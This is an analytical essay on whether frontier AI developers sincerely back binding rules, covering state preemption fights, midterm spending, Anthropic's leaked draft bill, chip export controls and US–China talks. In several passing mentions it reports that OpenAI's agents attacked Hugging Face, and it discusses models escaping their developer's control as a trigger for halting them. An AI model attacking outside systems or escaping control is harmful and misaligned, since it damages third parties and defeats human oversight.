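The nuisance of complying with fifty different state rulebooks is a reason to write one good federal rulebook. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have left careful developers with no legal protection against careless ones, which is the opposite of what a company afraid of its American rivals should want. Supporters could still cite competition with China, but that argument is weak against disclosure bills like those California and New York were then considering.

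Republicans tried again to block state AI laws late in 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, told Courier Newsroom that other bills were more appropriate, but that "they always look to attach it to something that they know will pass". The final bill left the measure out. The White House had also drafted an executive order against state AI laws, which BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* described from a leaked copy. Trump signed a version in December, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress.

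Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Neither the bills nor the override would have restrained the development of frontier models.

Anthropic responded on 10 June by urging Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Under the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month, a federal law should displace state laws only if it matches or exceeds the framework's strongest measures, and then only state rules on the same narrow functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

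By then, OpenAI had moved from the moratorium to its plan to build a national standard out of similar state laws. Altman toured Capitol Hill in June with a blueprint that included mandatory federal review of models, according to Semafor. Trump had just signed an order that only suggested companies share new models with the government for 30 days before release.

### Money in the midterms

The industry also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter AI regulation to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. The first candidate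 it set out to defeat was Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. Meta had put $65 million into politics by the autumn, then took back $25 million. The journalist Teddy Schleifer reported the refund in an October post, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

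If Leading the Future spent everything it planned, its budget and Meta's remaining $40 million would total about eight times Anthropic's donation. A developer that fears careless competitors gains nothing from lighter rules for everybody, so the spending by Meta and Brockman is hard to reconcile with a race argument about American rivals. Brockman's gifts are not OpenAI's, but he co-wrote both OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspecting authority and its November 2026 essay on limits to superintelligence. Anthropic's donation supports candidates who might vote for rules that bind Anthropic, although a company that gives $20 million can also expect access to those candidates.

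### The Senate in September 2026

On 9 September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Lehane wrote that Congress had several "serious" proposals and should act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

The proposal with the best chance of passing came from Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described what they were debating. Developers would have a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking them and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators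 were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and barring states from enforcing their own laws about some of the same risks. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks among the developers, while Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups who feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. OpenAI deserves credit for its support, since government auditors and a power to block models would have restrained it as much as its competitors. But the bill would also have overridden some state laws, which OpenAI had wanted since at least 2025, so we can't tell from its support which part of the bill attracted it.

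Anthropic had already objected in the summer. Newsquawk (2026), summarising a Punchbowl News report, said the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks to the public, which would strengthen the bill, and opposed an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, whose removal would weaken it. Both claims come second-hand from unnamed sources. If they are accurate, Anthropic had publicly asked for a power to block models since June but privately resisted one version of it in July.

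The talks stalled anyway. On 29 September Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not act until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The same day, he blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on a stricter bill, S.2938, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). There is no sign that any frontier developer took a public position on their bill or on the AI Safety Board. The same appears to be true of other bills, including Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before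 deployment and the AI Kill Switch Act (both described in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The two senators were asking for a vote in the same week that Amodei, Altman and Musk were publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down or be more careful. It would have been natural for them to support a government programme that examined all their models, even though a company can't endorse every bill and most bills never reach a vote.

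Republican leaders were unenthusiastic about the bills. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Trump, who would have to sign any bill, said that existing powers were adequate and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

### The White House Accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. Also on 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out that a government lawyer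 would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that races because it cannot trust its competitors to hold back should put little faith in a moral commitment, and none of the six signatories gave up anything by signing. Signing therefore doesn't show whether a company wants limits. It shouldn't count against the companies either, since refusing a president's invitation to promise good behaviour would not have been a sensible way to support regulation.

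### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to a few congressional offices. The draft is unusually useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as turning the June framework into legislation. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, which California's SB 53 does not. If the bill kept this test, it would have bound all of Anthropic's main American competitors.

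Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk they found.

The government could then stop a model only if the danger were foreseeable and imminent, and the expected harm exceeded either 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in losses. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

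The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The test concerns future danger, so Commerce could have argued that the same agents might do something much worse. But it would have had to convince a sceptical judge, while the agents were still at work, that this greater harm was imminent.

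The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would cancel most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would keep state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and the ordinary right to sue for damages. It appears to bar states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. That would conflict with a letter Anthropic sent to Governor Newsom on 15 October, the day before the leak, asking California to let its attorney general go to court to suspend a dangerous model.

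Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. By then, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking for an order barring further testing of its advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, state courts might have been unable to grant that order.

The most sympathetic reading of Anthropic's leaked draft bill came from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier developers had done. Bullock also judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill also overrides state frontier laws,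 but it lets the government write detailed rules and gives it a stronger emergency power to shut models down. Anthropic's draft was better in some ways, including having auditors work continuously, giving them better access to information, and letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Bullock suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still weaken the government's powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reasons for distrust, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the Commerce Department ordered it on 12 June to keep foreign nationals away from its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic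 Dispute*.

This matters for the sincerity test because if an official can use a rule against one company and spare its competitors, the rule doesn't bind everyone in practice, and a company that feels forced to race has good reason to fear it. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection. Anthropic's June framework contained another, which would have made the agency hold all equally capable models to the same standards.

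But distrust of the president does not explain why the draft would stop California from suspending a model. It also does not fully explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". He asked whether Anthropic would trust OpenAI to choose a good auditor, which is a question any developer worried about reckless competitors should have asked itself.

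Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role by comparing it with urgent workplace safety cases. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

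The table sets the draft beside what Anthropic asked for before and after it.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's proposal, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Deployment | Development, internal use and release | Training, internal use and release |
| When | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Capabilities pass a threshold without matching safety |
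| Who would decide | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Regulators |
| State laws | Congress may override a narrow set, after passing a rigorous law | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports; states could not suspend models | A federal floor, with states free to be stricter |

Bores pointed out that, by Anthropic's own June standard, a bill this weak should not have displaced any state law. The most likely innocent explanation is that Anthropic offered preemption to win votes in Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers before the election, and Cimino noted that some members were reluctant to pass anything that did not limit regulation at some level. Mowshowitz thought it was a poor time to make that concession, since Republicans looked likely to lose at least the House within weeks. The draft shows that Anthropic would settle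 in private for much less than it asked for in public, but not that it secretly opposes binding rules, since several of the draft's rules would have bound Anthropic itself.

### Chip export controls

Developers have agreed much more easily on restricting China's access to chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both support three export bills that would suspend sales of Blackwell chips to China, track Nvidia's AI chips abroad, and restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, according to The Business Times.

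None of these bills limits what an American developer may do. As the payoff table showed, forced and willing racers both gain from a rule that holds back only their rival, so a developer's support for export controls is not evidence that it would accept limits on itself. The controls may also make chips easier for American companies to buy, since Nvidia would have fewer customers to supply. Once in place, they weaken a developer's argument that a domestic safety law would let China win the race.

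The cost falls mostly on Nvidia. After months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

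### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The table shows where the main federal measures and the largest developers stood at the end of November. A dash means the company has no known public position.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Lobbied against | Supported | Supported | Supported | – | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
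| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill | Sceptical | Most supportive | – | – | – | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | – | – | – | – | – | Awaiting a vote |
| AI Safety Board bill | – | – | – | – | – | Cruz blocked it, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Circulated its own draft | – | – | – | – | Trahan is rewriting it |
| White House Accord | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No legal force |
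| Three chip export bills | Supports | Supports | – | – | – | In talks over the defence bill |

The rewritten FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to the floor Amodei wants. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go on without him. The new House majority makes the bill easier to pass there, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

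The chip bills are much closer to becoming law. Negotiators are trying to attach them to defence legislation that Congress must pass by the end of the year, and House leaders from both parties support adding chip restrictions. The first new federal limits on the AI race may therefore apply only to China.

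## Who has backed a binding international agreement?

Export controls slow China without its consent, but it can still race as fast as its chips allow. Those who argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China also slows down need an agreement that binds both countries to do so. A few treaties and drafts exist, but governments and developers have mostly supported the ones that would not slow them down.

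### A treaty, an appeal and a draft

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with nearly twice as many members as the EU, and countries outside it can also join the convention. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported that the United States signed alongside the EU and the United Kingdom. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and no country had ratified it by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean.

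The convention would have little effect on frontier developers even if it were in force. Governments must apply its rules to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can choose between applying the same rules and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention also leaves out national security and most research on systems not yet in use, where much of the race takes place. There is no sign that any frontier developer campaigned for or against it, which is unsurprising, since it would have required little of them and China took no part in it.

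In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, with strong enforcement. One of their examples was AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation. The signatories included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and Google DeepMind researcher Ian Goodfellow.

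None of their employers signed as a company. Company lawyers tend to dislike open-ended promises, so this is weak evidence against them. Still, most of the suggested red lines would only forbid things these developers say they don't intend to do, so a company afraid of reckless rivals could have endorsed the appeal without giving up much.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, went much further in November 2025 when it published the full text of a proposed treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors smaller training runs. Members would also track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The limit is a tenth of the threshold at which Anthropic's June 2026 framework starts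 to cover a developer, so no frontier developer could train a successor to its current models in the usual way.

The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would give up some useful AI and the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

No frontier developer has endorsed the draft. Amodei's silence is consistent with his view that a halt is undesirable for reasons besides rivalry. Hassabis's position is more awkward, because he said at Davos that he thought he would advocate a pause if every other big company agreed to one. The draft proposes a much harsher and longer pause than the one Emily Chang asked him about, so he could reasonably reject it, but he could also say which terms he would change.

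The United Nations has no competing treaty. Its General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras says that neither can lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

### The United States

In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and warned in the same speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, as Abiri reports. The statement had no legal force and set no limits, so the US refusal is weak evidence about whether the administration would accept a treaty that also restrained those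 regimes.

The refusal was broader seven months later, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Yet the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to enforce an existing treaty, the ban on biological weapons.

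Talks with Beijing have gone a little further. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI system, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*). Around the time of Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent named two risks that needed the leaders' attention, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, all of which Trump calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell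 the other.

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent, speaking before the next round of talks in November, said they were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. He also warned against illusions about how far the United States and China differ. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this.

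None of these agreements would slow either country's developers. In Shenzhen, on the day of that meeting, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has often warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But a rule that also bound China would hold both countries back. Treasury Secretary Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't would seem to support such a rule. Trump also called AI "almost completely good", which is a reason to keep going whatever rivals do, so only Bessent is making a race argument.

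The best defence of the administration is that it objects to the UN, not to a deal with Beijing. Two countries can negotiate faster than 193, and the United States and China matter most for frontier AI. The dialogue fits this defence, but it has produced no proposal to limit development, even a conditional one. If Bessent is right that the Chinese won't pause, Washington would lose very little by publicly offering a verified pause and letting Beijing refuse.

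### China

The sincerity test applies less clearly to the Chinese government. Abiri argues that officials in both countries use the idea of an arms race to avoid regulation, while Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But China presents itself as the champion of global AI governance, so we can ask how much its proposals would bind it.

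In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more joined soon afterwards, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports. The United States is not a member.

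China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the aim as the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for the benefit of all humanity. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the agreement covers only civilian AI. Members are supposed to align their rules and technical standards, help poorer countries build their AI industries, promote open-source models and address risks together. A council decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if every effort at consensus fails. The organisation can start work once three countries have ratified the agreement, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

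The listed functions do not include limiting how fast members train models, inspecting them or punishing anyone. The clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution. Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but it has adopted none so far. China's developers could race at full speed without breaking the agreement.

Parts of the agreement would even help China to race. One aim is an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI, which is hard to reconcile with American export controls. The agreement also promotes open-source models, which suits Chinese companies because they release many of their models for anyone to download. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China hopes to make such models the global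 default and so reduce its American rivals' market share and pricing power. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects China to use the organisation to make its approach to governing AI seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries, but adds that it could make AI safer if it led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously.

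Xi's own language is stronger. In the summer he said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems (Daily Sabah). Beijing also called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But at the Shenzhen summit Xi asked other leaders to keep trade and technology development open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), and he has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A country that is behind has good reason to want wider access to the technology, whether or not it would accept a limit on its own speed.

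The table compares the main texts. A dash means that no position is known.

| Text | Legal force | Limit on frontier development | United States | China | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Binding once in force; no ratifications by August 2026 | None | Signed | Not a party | – |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | None | Refused | Signed | – |
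| Red lines appeal, September 2025 | None; asks governments for an agreement | No AI that improves or copies itself without authorisation | – | – | Some employees signed, but no company did |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, November 2025 | Would bind its members | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | – | – | None has endorsed it |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Binding after three ratifications | None | Not a member | Founder | – |
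| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | None | None | Agreed | Agreed | – |

### What Altman and Amodei have asked for

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, so it was the right audience for anyone who wants a rule that applies to China. But it was unlikely to act, since the United States and China can each veto its decisions and the American government had rejected global control of AI there a year earlier.

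Some analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A developer gives up little by warning the Security Council, and could have done so whether it felt forced to race or wanted to. The specific terms the speakers have said they would accept are better evidence of sincerity.

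Altman's terms for China are vague. OpenAI revived its idea of an international agency in May, and in September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That comes close to rejecting the race argument, at least as an excuse for carelessness, but it does not describe an agreement.

Amodei has been more specific. In January 2026 he had written that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI. By September he had a ladder of possible agreements with them, which the Associated Press set out in an article republished as Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. From the easiest to the hardest, the governments could:

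1. ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
2. test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body;
3. set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be worth having, but it would not slow anyone down, and testing before release would still let companies race internally. Only the last two would remove the reason for racing. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei went no further in a CBS News interview than saying that America and China could probably agree to the biological weapons ban.

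He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" under the speed limit would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. A mild limit might also be easier to agree on than a pause, as a change to the earlier payoffs shows. Suppose joint restraint under the speed limit is worth 2 to a developer or country instead of 3, because it reduces the danger less, and keeping the limit while a rival cheats is worth 0 instead of −2, because the rival gains less ground. A race that both join is still worth 1. Then a forced racer should accept the limit if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to comply, instead of the 60% needed for a pause. So a country that trusts its rival too little for a pause might still sign a speed limit.

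But Amodei also wants any slowdown by American companies alone to be "limited by the lead" they have over China. If they slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps become able to dominate democracies militarily. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, but Amodei thinks developers need an extra year or two to make AI much safer. Unless the lead grows a lot, his reasoning therefore implies that getting this extra time would require an agreement with China near the top of his ladder.

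Amodei has put more effort into American rules and chip controls than into a binding international agreement. That may be realism, since a company can lobby Congress but has little influence in Beijing. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that the coordination a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic" in today's world. Shultz, a journalist, objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Shultz also thinks a company founder should not be inflaming relations with the country America most needs to work with.

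Other developers have been quieter about China's part in a slowdown. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and said that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA. Meta's chief executive wants to slow geopolitical rivals, but Wang's call for researchers to change course is not a proposal that two governments could sign. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, observed in September that key groups might not take up the idea of pacing until Washington or Beijing treated it as a priority or at least a possibility. Developers may be waiting for governments, while the American government points to competition from the developers' Chinese rivals.

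### The Baruch Plan

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. A year after the original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, the United States offered to put the technology under international control.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the offer to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines, and would have the right to inspect every country. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

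On paper this was an excellent multilateral rule, with inspectors, penalties and no exemption for the country proposing it. The Soviet Union distrusted the order of the steps. It would have to open its territory and give up its own bomb project early, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and would always know how to make more. Five days after the United States presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before working out a system of inspection. The United States would not disarm without inspection, and it tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

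Historians still disagree about how sincere the offer was. The Soviet refusal does not settle this, because Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme and might have turned down any terms. But if the side that is ahead proposes to freeze everyone in place, it would end up with something close to the 5 points for racing alone, and its rival with something close to −2. The side that is ahead would want that rule whether or not it felt forced to race. Its offer is better evidence of sincerity if it gives up part of its advantage early, before it can be sure the other side will do the same.

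An American proposal to slow AI would invite the same suspicion. In Amodei's missile comparison, both sides keep a deterrent, but he also wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and Beijing is likely to notice that. The Townhall column recounts a conversation in which its author reminded a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear arms. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

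### Salib's bargain

Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that China will not agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. Cutting off advanced chips is the obvious way to throttle it.

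Suppose an agreement that keeps China in second place is worth 0 to China, and the race is worth 1. China should refuse to sign, and better inspections wouldn't help, because China would be worse off under the agreement than in the race even if everyone complied. The United States could make the agreement worth more to China, for example by letting it catch up, or make the race worth less. If throttling lowered the value of the race to −1, China would do better to sign.

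The threat works only if the United States would drop it if China signed. If Washington meant to keep its chip controls whatever China did, China would be worse off whether it signed or raced, and would have no more reason to sign than before. The threat might also backfire by convincing Beijing that the United States had always aimed to hold China down, which could make China race harder with the chips it has. And if Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, restricting its chip supply might help start that race.

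Salib's argument suggests testing whether American developers would trade chip controls for a Chinese slowdown, which is a harder test than whether they support a treaty in general. Anthropic and OpenAI both back tighter chip controls. A company that races only because its rivals force it to should be willing to give up at least some of the controls for a slowdown it could verify, while a company that wants them in order to stay ahead would want to keep them even after a deal. Neither company appears to have said which it would do.

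## Can a developer that means what it says still oppose a bill?

Companies that oppose an AI bill usually say they share its aims. OpenAI and Meta did so in 2024 when they objected to California's SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), saw an "important and appropriate role" for government regulation and asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Such statements are easy to make, but they may be true. A developer can sincerely want every company to slow down and still have good reasons to reject a particular bill.

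### What a sincere developer might object to

A sincere developer may oppose a bill that binds it more tightly than its rivals. California's SB 53, for example, puts lighter duties on a well-funded newcomer with little revenue. A strict law with the same gap would be close to unilateral restraint for a developer that sees such a newcomer as its most dangerous rival.

A bill may also regulate the wrong thing. If it covers only the release of models, companies can keep racing internally. If it prescribes precautions too early, it may miss the real dangers. Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025.

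A developer may also oppose a bill because its burden outweighs its benefit. In the first payoff table, a rule that moved both developers from racing to restraint was worth 2 points to a forced racer. Most actual bills require documents and audits, which might be worth a tenth of that, so heavy paperwork could outweigh the benefit. But competitors have to do the same paperwork, so a developer with this objection should call the bill wasteful rather than claim that it would make the developer fall behind.

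A weak law can also spoil the chance of a better one, because legislators who have just passed an AI law tend to move on to other things. Suppose that having no law is worth 1 to a forced racer, a weak law 1.5 and a strong law 3. If the weak law passes, the strong one never will. If the weak law fails, the strong one passes with probability *p*. Opposing the weak law is then worth

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*,

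which is more than 1.5 if *p* is above one in four. The calculation leaves out any harm that happens while everyone waits, which would raise the bar.

People who want stricter AI rules also reason this way. Hashim argued that Anthropic's leaked draft bill could forestall stronger regulation, and Mowshowitz thought it "not obvious" that the draft would make anyone safer than having no new law. Neither wanted to avoid regulation, so opposing a binding bill does not prove that a developer wants to race. If a company says it opposes a bill because it wants a better law, we can check whether it then works for that law.

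### Does the bill reach the rival that the developer names?

Another common objection is that the bill does not cover the competitor who matters. Whether this is right depends on whom the developer has been blaming for the race.

| Rival named | Law of a large state | Federal law | Verified agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other big American developers | Binds all that do business there | Binds them all | Binds them through their own government |
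| A newcomer below the legal threshold | Misses it, unless legislators change the threshold | Same | Depends on the limits agreed |
| Chinese developers | Reaches those that sell there, with little effect on their work at home | Much the same | Binds them |

A developer that blames China for the race can therefore object that SB 1047 would not have covered its competitors, but one that blames American companies cannot. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason for *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* that no American law would matter if bad actors abroad built a catastrophic AI. He is right about that case, but American companies can cause disasters too, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

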